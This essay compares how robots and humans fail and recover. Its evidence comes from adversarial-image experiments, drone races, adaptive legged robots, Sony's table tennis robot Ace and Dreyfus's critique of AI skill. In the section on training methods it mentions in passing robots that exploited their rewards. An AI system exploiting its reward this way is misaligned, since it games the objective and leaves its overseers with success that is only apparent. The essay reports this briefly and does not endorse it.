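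The changes in that experiment were fairly large and might have hidden important parts of the pictures. Three further experiments therefore used smaller changes, unlimited viewing time and almost 400 people each. In one, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, say of an omelette, and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat. Neither looked much like a cat, but a computer had altered one so that networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. People's choices shifted when the question changed from cats to trucks, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture.

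The effect was reliable but very small. When no color value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. In a separate test with single pictures and changes of up to 16 levels, people rarely misidentified what the photographs showed.

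Earlier studies disagreed about whether people share these errors. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often guess how a network would label strange patterns and altered pictures. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for superficial cues and the answer options. The paired photographs avoid some of these problems, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. The results also give some support to the idea that adversarial patterns reflect real regularities in photographs, since human vision is slightly sensitive to these patterns too.

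The 52% figure does not measure how badly a picture designed to fool people could mislead them. The computer searched for changes that would fool networks, and people saw only the results. A search aimed at human vision might find changes that mislead people much more, but nobody can trace how every small change would affect a person's judgment, as a computer can for a network.

### First attempts and later ones

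People often do badly on their first attempt under changed conditions and much better soon afterwards. In the basketball experiments, the skilled women took six shots at a time before moving to a new distance, and Keetch reports that the first shot in each group was far less accurate than the other five. This was as true at the free-throw line as anywhere else. The first step onto the stopped sled and the first reaches against a new force were also poor, although the reaches took much longer to recover.

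The range of human skill therefore depends on how many attempts a test allows. If Reynolds and Bronstein had stopped after one trial, their participants would have looked unable to walk safely onto a stationary surface. Over ten trials, they recovered strikingly quickly. This supports a weaker version of the claim that skilled copers adjust to unpractised situations. They usually do, but they may need to make a mistake first.

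Recovery also depends on noticing the mistake. A missed shot, a lurch or a bent reach is obvious to the person who makes it. Nothing alerted the Candidate Masters to their mistake, because smothered mate did win the game, and they missed another solution that was well within their ability. Nothing alerted the people looking at altered photographs either, and the task would not have taught them to resist the alterations. Human skill adapts best when people can feel or see their errors, and experts can keep making a mistake indefinitely if its results seem good enough.

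## Do robot and human failures differ in kind?

Basketball players, chess masters and people stepping onto stopped escalators all fail in ways that depend on what they have practised. Failure alone therefore doesn't show that robots lack the skill people have, but a critic can still argue that robots' failures differ in kind from people's, meaning that they have different causes or a different structure. If robots only fail more often, the difference is one of degree.

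Suppose two typists each make five errors a page. The first sometimes hits a neighbouring key, mostly when tired, and usually corrects it. The second types "their" wherever "there" belongs and never corrects it. They have the same error rate, but the second doesn't know which word to use. A third typist who hits neighbouring keys 20 times a page and corrects most of them is much worse than the first, but makes the same kind of error.

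Failures can differ in what sets them off, whether the agent notices, whether it recovers within the attempt, how fast it relearns, and how much skill remains until then. Drone racing allows an unusually close comparison on several of these points, because human pilots steer by video from a camera on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that works out its position from a camera and a motion sensor and flies with a policy trained in simulation. Swift raced three human champions through seven gates, won 15 of 25 races, and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four were due to collisions with gates and four to collisions with the opponent.

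### What sets a failure off

Changes in appearance provide the best evidence of a difference. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that human pilots cope with lighting that markedly alters how a track looks, whereas Swift's vision system can fail if the track doesn't look as it did in training. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the roboticist Guido de Croon expected wind, less clearly defined gates and rival drones to cause difficulty too.

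Later drones have overcome some of Swift's limits. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with instruments that helped the team tune it, and was competitive with a champion in an arena without such instruments. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with one camera and a motion sensor that beat three human world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. But this drone's vision relied heavily on the gates being rectangular, whereas people can adapt to other shapes without training.

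MonoRace is also the best counterexample, because it tolerated a disturbance that most people would consider much larger than a new gate shape. Electrical interference from a badly placed cable filled its images with purple bars and displaced strips. The drone completed both laps of one flight with half its images corrupted. In another, with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through a gate before hitting the next one. Its software ignored gate corners that did not fit its estimated position and continued to estimate its movement from its motion sensor.

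Some triggers of failure affect both people and robots. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes a January 2026 final between the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from TII Racing. Kim complained of turbulence from the other drone, and a researcher on the opposing team said that nearby drones can disturb a robot's sensors until it loses control. Kim also said he was so nervous that he couldn't breathe, and such nervousness has no obvious counterpart in the robot.

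Some changes cause both robots and people to fail, some cause only robots to fail, and some cause only people to fail. These differences don't support the simple claim that robots fail under small changes and people only under large ones.

### Whether the agent notices

A robot arm that lifts after an empty grasp has missed an error that a person would normally feel. Some robots do detect errors, though. In hard turns, the motion sensor on the MonoRace drone exceeded its limit of 16 times gravity and gave wildly inaccurate readings, which made the drone misjudge its position. Bahnam and colleagues added a check that compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and used the prediction if the two differed too much. The controller that won the main time trial crashed in two of four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it. These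 are small numbers, but the drone was detecting a fault in its own sensor.

A similar check can also hide a failure. In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) flew a drone with a soft, springy frame into a wall at 5 metres per second. Its standard autopilot, which is conventional software and not a learned policy, ignores speed measurements that differ too much from its own estimate. On impact, the drone reversed direction within tens of milliseconds, so the autopilot rejected the correct new measurements as errors for a second or more. In one trial, the drone was moving backwards at over 4 metres per second while its estimated speed stayed near zero.

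When a measurement differs sharply from a prediction, either could be wrong. MonoRace's check was useful because its sensor was wrong, but after the collision, the autopilot's prediction was wrong, and it limited the evidence that could have corrected it. The Candidate Masters who missed the short checkmate had a similar problem, because the solution they already knew drew their eyes back to the same squares.

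Hermeler and colleagues' remedy combined a learned policy that takes over after a collision with a test for when to return control to the autopilot. The drone passes the test if, for a tenth of a second, its estimated speed roughly agrees with the measurements and it is nearly level and rotating slowly. The three failures at 5 metres per second all happened after the drone had passed this test. In one, the autopilot estimated a slight descent while the drone was climbing at 2.5 metres per second. The test did not separately check vertical movement, and it stopped monitoring once the autopilot was back in control.

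Both systems detect only the kinds of trouble their designers anticipated. People also miss errors, but they can notice many that nobody has prepared them for, such as a lurch on a motionless sled. This contrast is better evidence of a difference in kind than the false claim that robots never notice failure.

People also take fewer risks when they notice that a failure would have serious consequences. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift has no information about its opponent and always flies for the fastest expected time. Kim often let his rival lead early and flew cleanly until the rival crashed. Bahnam and colleagues had slower, more reliable controllers, one of which completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, but the team chose which controller to use.

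### Whether it recovers within the attempt

Recovery looks like the clearest difference in racing. Kaufmann and colleagues, who had not trained Swift to recover after a crash, report that human pilots can crash at full speed and still finish the track if the drone works. Recovery was still a problem in January 2026, when the TII Racing drone, tied with Kim at four wins each, clipped a gate in the deciding race and could not continue. "He fell, and he was able to recover," the TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi told Dajani. The organiser, A2RL, reports that TII Racing set the fastest lap of the championship, so the drone did not lack speed.

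Human pilots don't always recover either. MonoRace won its three knockout races against human pilots, and the official results list no finishing time for any of them. The results list no time for MonoRace in the final either, so presumably both drones crashed in that race.

The best counterexample is the learned policy in REFLEX. It brought the drone back under control after 19 of 22 impacts at about 5 metres per second, compared with 1 of 14 for the standard autopilot. Fifteen of the recoveries came one after another in a single flight. The policy works from the motion sensor's readings and an estimate of which way is down, without needing the drone's position or speed. It learned in simulation, where 70% of the practice episodes began in states that Hermeler and colleagues had recorded after 47 real collisions.

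These trials were easier than a race in some respects. The soft frame survived the impacts, the wall was flat, and a tracking system in the room triggered the policy and supplied measurements to the autopilot. Hermeler and colleagues also did not test a conventional recovery controller with the other improvements in place, so the comparison doesn't show that learning was essential. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) deals with a later stage of a crash. Its policy used only onboard sensors to return a drone to a stable hover from any position on the ground. Neither drone had to find its place on a track and finish a race, but both results show that a learned controller can recover from situations like those that ended Swift's races.

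Researchers' priorities may explain part of the gap in recovery. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, classified 21 groups of methods by the main work that remains before a robot can use them. They assigned none to safety and recovery, and concluded that stopping safely and resuming after a failure had not yet become a central research target. Racing pilots, by contrast, have a lot of experience of crashing. The difference in recovery is large, but it seems to come from what each has practised, just as robot arms recover better after training on recoveries.

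### How fast it relearns

Robots may differ from people most in what happens after a failure. In *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of what robot design can borrow from the nervous system, Zhang and Deng (2026) argue that a robot stops learning on the day it goes into use. They note that the brain adjusts to a new tool or a heavier door within minutes and improves weak parts of a skill over weeks. They also report that none of the three usual training stages of a vision-language-action model feeds experience from use back into the model.

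In the simple model of human reaching, each attempt corrects a fraction *a* of the remaining error. For people adapting to a new force, *a* is small but positive. If Zhang and Deng are right, *a* is zero for most robots in use, so more attempts would not reduce their error, and their failures would differ in kind from human ones.

Some robots do adapt while they work, however. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, gave a four-legged robot an estimator that works out how far its joints are departing from their expected behavior. If *d* is the actual disturbance and *e* the estimate, then

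rate of change of *e* = L(*d* − *e*),

where L sets the speed of correction. This has the same form as the model of human reaching, except that the correction happens continuously and not once per attempt. For a constant load and an L of 1 per second, the uncorrected part falls to 37% after one second and 5% after three. The motors compensate for the estimated disturbance, and the learned policy also receives the estimate.

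The robot carried 11.5 kilograms, nearly its own weight, although it had trained with at most 3 kilograms of extra mass. In simulation, it recovered from an 80-newton sideways push in 65% less time than one comparison controller and 76% less than another. In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a similar estimator on a humanoid, which shifted its posture to compensate for uneven hand loads it had never encountered in training.

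The equation implies that such a robot should show an after-effect, as people do. If someone suddenly removed the load, the motors would briefly keep compensating for it. But engineers wrote the equation, and the policy's connections stay the same throughout. The robot does not remember the load, so it would have to estimate it again the next day.

MonoRace's team solved a problem like the one the moved camera caused for the cup-placing arm. A crash or repair could change the angle of the drone's camera, so the team would then fly the track with one of the safer controllers. Afterwards, a program adjusted the assumed angle until the gates' predicted positions in the images matched their actual ones. In ten simulated tests, data from a single flight reduced errors of up to 2 degrees to less than 1 degree on average. People need a couple of hundred reaches to adapt fully to a new force, so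 one flight is fast by comparison. However, the team had to decide when to run the program, which worked because they had given it the gates' dimensions and told it which angles to adjust.

Other robots, such as those running π∗0.6, improve from their own attempts between rounds of training, so learned controllers can relearn. The remaining difference is that robots adapt very quickly to changes for which engineers have provided a mechanism, while people adapt more slowly but to a much wider range of changes, without anyone choosing what to adjust.

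### How much skill remains

Some robots lose almost all of their ability to do a task when conditions change, as π0.5 did under the strongest motion blur. People usually keep more of theirs. For example, when skilled basketball players shoot from somewhere other than the free-throw line, they lose only the extra accuracy they have at the line.

Both patterns have exceptions. TBD-VLA kept most of its success under the same blur, and the Candidate Masters, whose skill was otherwise intact, all failed on one chess problem while a familiar solution was available.

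In one visual task, people seemed more brittle than image networks, but the difference may have come from how the test images were chosen. People can recognise an airplane from a small patch of a photograph showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops abruptly if the patch gets slightly smaller. The networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, which seemed to show that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. The experimenters had chosen these patches by testing people, however. When other researchers used patches chosen by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped abruptly.

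### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a difference in behavior need not reflect a difference in ability. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a tired speaker who says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

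Psychologists use this distinction to compare infants and animals with adults. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. In other cases the difference remains under a fairer test. A chimpanzee can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one named Nim with sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the ability than a failure to speak would be.

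Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. When researchers searched for image alterations that would fool networks even through a simulated human retina, the altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels.
- Adapt the task to each of them, as in the experiment with patches.

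Differences in training also matter. Many image networks label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, whereas people go by the shape. After researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer revealed the category, the networks went by shape too. Firestone considered these alternative explanations, but one difference remained. Nine networks of a common type performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. This result applies to those networks and not to every learned system.

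A comparison can also be unfair because it overestimates people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls critics' tendency to score machines against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation". *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also warns that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such experiments.

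For a robot, a fair test would give it and a person the same sensors, delay, body and practice. The races against Swift met only some of these conditions:

| | Swift | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before acting | 40 ms | 220 ms on average |
| Camera images per second | 30 | 120 |
| Motion sensor | Yes | No |
| Drone | Same weight, shape and propulsion | Same weight, shape and propulsion |
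| Preparation | Simulation, adjusted with some real flight data | Earlier racing experience and a week on the track |

At 22 metres per second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels 0.9 metres during Swift's 40-millisecond delay and 4.8 metres during a human pilot's 220-millisecond delay. Swift's shorter delay may therefore explain part of its advantage in tight turns. A2RL described its January 2026 contest as a like-for-like comparison because the robots had only a camera and a motion sensor, but human pilots don't feel the drone's movements.

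These inequalities can't easily explain why people recovered better. The pilots could fly on after a crash despite a longer delay and no motion sensor. Their faster camera may have helped, but experience of crashing is a more likely explanation. The robot arm's failure to notice a slipping cup, however, may be due to its sensors and not to what it learned. According to Zhang and Deng, touch lets people correct a slipping grip within a tenth of a second, before they see the slip. An arm with only cameras has no such signal.

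Dreyfus might object to separating competence from the body in this way, since he thought skill depended on having a particular kind of body and did not consist of inner knowledge. If he was right, lacking touch makes a robot arm less skilled, rather than just preventing it from using skill it already has. A matched test is still useful on his view, because it doesn't need to isolate any inner knowledge to show what another agent can do with the same body and senses.

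### A person at the robot's controls

A tester could run such a test with the cup-placing arm. A person in another room would operate the arm by remote control, using a screen that showed only the policy's camera images and the arm's position readings. The controls would allow the same movements as the policy's commands, with the same delay. Once the person had practiced enough to match the policy's success rate, the tester would turn the camera by 15 degrees without warning. The person and the policy would then each attempt the same 100 placements. The tester would record the first few separately, since people often improve quickly after a bad start.

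Drone racing already comes close to this arrangement, because the pilots see only video and fly the same kind of drone as the robot. But Swift and the champions competed on one unchanged track. To measure the difference in robustness that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, a tester would have to dim the lights or tilt both cameras and compare how much each side's performance fell.

The results for the arm could turn out in several ways:

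- If the person also kept missing the saucer, the new view might not allow accurate placement without more practice. The robot's misses would then be poor evidence that it lacks a human skill.
- If the person missed at first and then improved while the robot kept missing, the same change would have set off both failures, and the difference would be in relearning.
- If the person succeeded from the start, the images and controls must have been good enough, so the robot could not blame its sensors or body.
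- If both failed about equally often, the tester would need to check whether they failed in the same placements.

The last comparison has to allow for chance. Suppose each succeeds in 70 of the 100 placements. If their failures were unrelated, they would get the same result in about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of placements. Agreement beyond chance is

(observed agreement − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58).

If the robot and the human got the same result in 79 placements, this measure would be 0.5, which suggests that many placements were hard for both. A value near zero would suggest that their failures had different causes, even though they failed equally often.

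Even if the person succeeded immediately, one explanation could be memory. The person can remember how the arm responded to the last command, but many policies use only their current readings. The tester could remove this advantage by having a different person choose each movement from a single set of readings. If these people also missed the saucer, the robot's lack of memory would be enough to explain its failure.

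Practice is harder to equalise, because everyone has spent a lifetime seeing objects from different angles. The tester could mirror the video to make the person's experience less helpful, or retrain the policy with many camera positions other than the one used in the test. If the retrained policy placed the cup as well as the person did, the original failure came from a narrow training history. If it still failed with the same view, controls, delay and memory as the person, its case would be more like Nim's, and the critic would have good evidence of a difference in kind.

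## Does brittleness refute coping or show only narrow skill?

Even if a matched test showed that a robot arm fails differently from a person, critics and defenders could still disagree about what follows. The arm fails when the saucer moves, but the dispute is also about what it was doing when it succeeded. There are four main positions:

- The robot never coped, and its failures expose what had produced its successes all along. Dreyfus came closest to this in print, but he was writing about robots that did not learn.
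- The robot copes within narrow limits. This is a reconstruction, which extends to robots what Shepherd and Sosa say about human skill.
- Coping comes in degrees, and the robot has some of it. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, come close to this view.
- The failures count against particular training methods, not against learned control. Rafiee and Sutton criticise one such method in print, but using their criticism to answer the argument from brittleness is also a reconstruction.

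### Dreyfus's case against earlier robots

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) praised Rodney Brooks's MIT robots, which navigated by constantly checking their sensors instead of an internal map, as an important advance. But he compared them to ants, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to the changing significance of those features.

Dreyfus also discussed Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game about penguins kicking blocks of ice. Pengi treated a nearby block as something to kick. He thought this captured something real, since a person absorbed in leaving a room deals with the door as a way out and not as an object with properties. But he objected that a rule determined each response, that Pengi learned nothing, and that its designers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

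Dreyfus would have had the same objection to Pengi even if it had won every game. To extend that objection to learned controllers, a critic has to use brittleness as evidence that they, too, respond only to fixed features. The best evidence is a revealing pattern of errors, as when the instruction changed from soup to tomato sauce and the arm still tended to go for the soup. Pengi's programmers chose the features it responded to. The arm's features were selected in training, but they were just as fixed once training ended.

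A defender can reply that such patterns belong to particular policies. After training on altered recordings, π0.5 mostly stopped going for whatever object filled its view, although the robot and network design were unchanged. The retrained policy may have relied on some subtler fixed feature, but the critic would need new evidence for this, because the old failures had largely gone. Relying on familiar features is also compatible with skill, since expert basketball players shoot worse from unfamiliar angles.

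Some critics think that coping requires conscious experience. Brittleness doesn't strengthen their argument, because they could deny that even a faultless robot copes.

### How far does a robot's body help?

Dreyfus wrote in 2002 that disembodied networks were at "a serious disadvantage". He thought the odds against them were overwhelming, but he did not say that they could never cope. According to Dreyfus, such a network has no up and down, no front and back, no boundary between inside and outside, no direction in which it moves more easily, and no emotion.

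A robot's body supplies several of these. A legged robot can fall down, and usually walks forwards more easily than sideways. An arm can reach some things and not others. If the robot learns by moving, its body also affects what it encounters and how often. Dreyfus thought this effect helped people to generalize in similar ways. But many robots learn in simulation, so a simulated body shapes their learning, and the designer still defines success.

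By 2007, Dreyfus wanted an agent whose world is organized around its own needs, interests and bodily capacities. He clearly did not think that having a body was enough, since Brooks's robots had bodies. The performance of recent robots also suggests that a body doesn't remove the disadvantage. Zhang and Deng observe that policies trained on over a million recorded movements from dozens of robots still fail at tasks that are simple for a seven-year-old, who has had only one body and seven years to learn.

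Dreyfus may also have overstated the body's importance. According to 国 (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins replied that social practices, not the biological body, are the core of human cognition. If Collins is right, a robot may gain less from a more human body than from taking part in what people do. Either way, giving a robot a body addresses only the part of Dreyfus's objection about orientation and movement, not the part about needs and satisfaction.

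### Is the training to blame?

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a learning system can evaluate its own behavior and whether its standards of success are its own. They think supervised learning fails both tests, because its outputs can be judged only by comparing them with labels that people provided. Supervised learning also treats learning as something that happens once, from a fixed set of data. Reinforcement learning does better in their view, since the agent gathers its own data by acting and learns from the results. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, but he and Rafiee say it only approximates what living agents do.

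Much of the evidence on behavior cloning fits the narrow-skill reading. Cloned policies often fail to recover because their demonstrations contain few recoveries, and they improve when engineers add more. A gap in one set of demonstrations does not justify rejecting the whole method of learning from data.

Switching to reinforcement learning does not remove every problem, however. Dreyfus expected it to free networks from their dependence on examples chosen by people, but he still thought the problem of similarity was "endemic to learning", whether a trainer supplies the right responses or the network finds them itself. The walking robot that fell when its sense of upright was off by 3 degrees had learned by reinforcement, as had the robots that exploited their rewards.

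The defence also risks becoming impossible to refute. Whether a robot fails because its camera has moved or because a cup is unfamiliar, a defender can say that its training lacked such cases. To avoid this, the defender should say in advance which changes absent from training a better method ought to handle. Some methods have passed tests of this kind. Training against false sensor readings helped the walking robot on a wet board, and broad training on human behavior helped Helix 2.5 with chores in unfamiliar homes.

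Zhang and Deng's criticism that robots stop learning once deployed applies to both behavior cloning and reinforcement learning as engineers usually use them. Better training beforehand would leave a robot with less to learn after deployment, but it would not enable the robot to learn then.

### A robot that beats professionals at table tennis

Many of the robots in these arguments fail at tasks most adults find easy. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, is a harder case for the critic because it plays against experts who are trying to make it miss. According to *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, twelve sensors track the ball's position and spin, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation controls an arm with eight joints. The policy runs 1,000 times a second, so it can change the stroke while the ball is in the air.

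In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who trained for about 20 hours a week, and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026), which summarizes the paper published in *Nature* a year later, reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals but won one game.

Ace then improved quickly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat a professional in December 2025 and played eight more between February and April 2026, all of whom had current or recent world rankings and had never faced it.

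| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% three weeks later | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

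Ace won at least one match against every player except Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the four men's. With so few matches, this could be chance, or Ono's style may have worked well against Ace. Shiomi did worse in her second set of matches, but the team was still changing the robot, so we can't tell how much either side had adapted to the other.

The team had retrained the policy on a new range of shots, including some from the 2025 matches and from internal matches against professionals. It also added a reward for moving early to a good hitting position, because professionals' shots left Ace less time to react. Other changes included a larger network, better simulated physics, stronger motors, a lighter base and faster detection of the ball. Ace's improvement therefore can't be attributed to the retraining alone.

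Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, said that Ace made no mistakes in a steady rally. She guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence. She also noticed that Ace moved into position, stopped and then hit, which she considered typical of the strongest players. The engineers had rewarded Ace for getting into position early, but coaches also tell pupils to do this, and the instruction doesn't make the pupils' footwork less skilled.

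### What opponents found

Ace handles some hard-to-simulate conditions well. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that Ace reacted quickly when a ball clipped the net and changed direction. An arm that changes its stroke when the ball moves unexpectedly is doing much of what Dreyfus's tennis player does when she senses a swing going wrong.

In the 2025 matches, Ace consistently returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second, but spin in expert play can exceed 160 turns per second. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes other weaknesses. Some of Ace's replies to extreme smashes landed on the table in simulation but flew too far in reality. Ace also tended to hit the ball soon after the bounce, even when stepping back would have been better, and the team thought this might limit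 its variety of shots. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that most of the learning concerned the control of individual strokes, and that tactics during a rally and strategy over a match could be improved.

Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, found a tactical weakness of this kind. He told Sony AI, in comments quoted by Dunham for Reuters, that Ace returned complex spin when he served with complex spin. When he used a simple "knuckle" serve, Ace's return was simpler too, and he could attack it. Ace kept returning the ball, unlike some robot arms, which fail when a camera moves. But it kept giving him the same opening, which a human opponent would probably have noticed after losing a few points.

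Peter Dürr, the project's leader, acknowledged that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and said his team was working on this. In the 2026 version, the policy can play nine kinds of shot, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. Ace varies these shots to be less predictable, but that isn't the same as working out an opponent's weaknesses.

Hirano missed this mental side of the game. Against a person, she said, she can guess what her opponent expects and press harder when the opponent is discouraged, but Ace "just resets" after a mistake. This made Ace harder to play against. It also means she was trying to read Ace's state of mind, while Ace, as far as anyone has reported, was not trying to read hers.

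Ace may have less need to read its opponent because it responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 0.4 metres in 20 milliseconds and 4.6 metres in 230, which is longer than the table. People therefore have to anticipate where many shots will go before the opponent hits them. In *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), the engineer John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, says the team used "sledgehammer techniques". His complaint is a good reason not to infer from Ace's victories that it has every skill its opponents have. It doesn't show that Ace has no skill, since Sony AI limited the robot's speed and reach so that it could not win simply by hitting the ball faster than any human could.

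### Is one game enough for coping?

There is a strong case that Ace, the table tennis robot, copes skillfully within a narrow domain. Dreyfus used tennis and chess as examples of coping, so he could not exclude table tennis for being a game. The official rules fix the size of the table for everyone, so Ace's designers did not shrink the domain to suit their robot. Spin, speed and placement vary constantly, and opponents look for the combinations that Ace handles worst. Ace's record against professionals is hard to explain unless the robot responds appropriately to most of this variation.

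The robot's habit of hitting early does not necessarily disqualify it either, since Dreyfus was willing to count as an expert the tennis player who could only chop at the ball.

Ace's dependence on its cameras is harder to excuse. They stand around the court, whereas human players can play in another hall without anyone installing or calibrating equipment. On Shepherd's account, the cameras may count as part of Ace. If so, moving one would test the robot itself and not just its surroundings. Ace's matches don't show how it would perform after such a change. At present, we can say only that Ace copes with table tennis on a court fitted with its own cameras, which is a narrower achievement than coping with table tennis in general.

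Dreyfus's deeper objection to narrow domains was that researchers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem of relevance by using "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which only a few features could matter and the programmer knew them all. Attempts to extend these programs to ordinary life failed. Ace's designers likewise decided that the policy should receive the ball's position and spin, whereas a child who takes up table tennis has to learn to watch the ball and, later, the opponent's wrist.

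Chapman, who helped write Pengi, thought robots needed a different challenge. In the Nautilus interview *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), he recalls proposing in 1990 that researchers teach a robot to dance. Nobody wins or loses at dancing, and partners never finish learning. Table tennis lacks this openness because the score settles who is doing better, which is partly why it suits reinforcement learning.

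These objections show that success at table tennis would not carry over to ordinary life, and that engineers partly decided what matters. They don't show that Ace fails to cope with the ball. Given the position and spin, Ace still has to find which of countless possible strokes suits each shot. No programmer wrote a rule for that, whereas Agre and Chapman did for Pengi. A critic who says that learned controllers never cope would have to explain this ability without pointing to a collapse in performance, because Ace rarely collapses in its own domain.

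### Does coping come in degrees?

Rafiee and Sutton separate several features of an agent's engagement with the world, including continual interaction, the dependence of perception on action, and standards of its own. A system can have some of these and lack others, which suggests that Ace might cope to some degree, more than the cup-placing arm and less than Hirano. But Rafiee and Sutton insist that they are comparing structures, and that a similar structure does not make two things equivalent.

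Dreyfus would suspect a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any progress on a simple version of a problem is progress towards the full version. He quotes his brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. If coping requires needs and concerns, a robot that learns to return more balls may come no closer to having needs or concerns.

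The objection is fair when applied to predictions about where progress will lead, but less effective against a comparison of what agents can do now. Human skill certainly varies in degree, but there is no single scale for comparing agents. Ace reacts faster than Hirano and is steadier in a rally, but she can change her plan during a match after noticing a weakness. The five points on which robot and human failures can differ don't form a single scale either, since a robot may recover well and relearn badly. Saying that Ace copes "70%" as well as a professional would hide the differences that matter to Dreyfus. A list of what Ace adjusts to, how fast, and who makes the adjustment would be more useful.

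Rafiee and Sutton also see a difference in kind between a network that has learned to predict and an agent that understands its surroundings through action. A video-generating network that has learned the sequence of traffic lights can predict green, yellow and red, but it has nothing to fall back on when the light breaks. They think the agent could intervene, explore and decide what to do next. Ace is somewhere between the two. It can handle a ball that clips the net, but it relies on engineers when an opponent finds a serve that works against it.

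### If failure counts against coping, does success count for it?

Robots are becoming more robust, so a critic who relies on brittleness should say what would follow if it disappeared. Let C be the hypothesis that a robot copes and R the result that it performs well under changed conditions. Then

P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R).

Suppose a critic gives C, the claim that the robot is genuinely coping, a probability of 0.30 before a test. The critic thinks the robot has a 40% chance of passing and would lower C to 0.20 if it failed. The probability before the test must equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each result. So 0.30 = 0.4*x* + 0.6 × 0.20, and *x*, the probability of C after a pass, must be 0.45. A critic who counts failure as evidence against coping must therefore count success as evidence for it.

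Passing and failing a robustness test need not be equally strong evidence about whether a robot copes. Suppose that 80% of copers would pass and only 10% of other robots would. A pass then multiplies the odds of coping by 8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If 50% of the other robots could pass by some other means, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.6 and a failure by 0.4, so a failure would be stronger evidence than a pass. The more ways there are to be robust without coping, the less we can learn from the test.

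### Robots that succeed by thinking

In *AA-Robotics-Sim*, a test from November 2026, general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) explains that each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Changes like these defeat many learned policies, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

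The models carried over what they had learned as stored lessons, which Dreyfus thought experts do not need to consult. They read their notes and ran their code, but their weights did not change. Their ability also did not come mainly from practice with a body. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models' progress in robotics came from general scaling, not from a concerted effort to improve their robotics skills.

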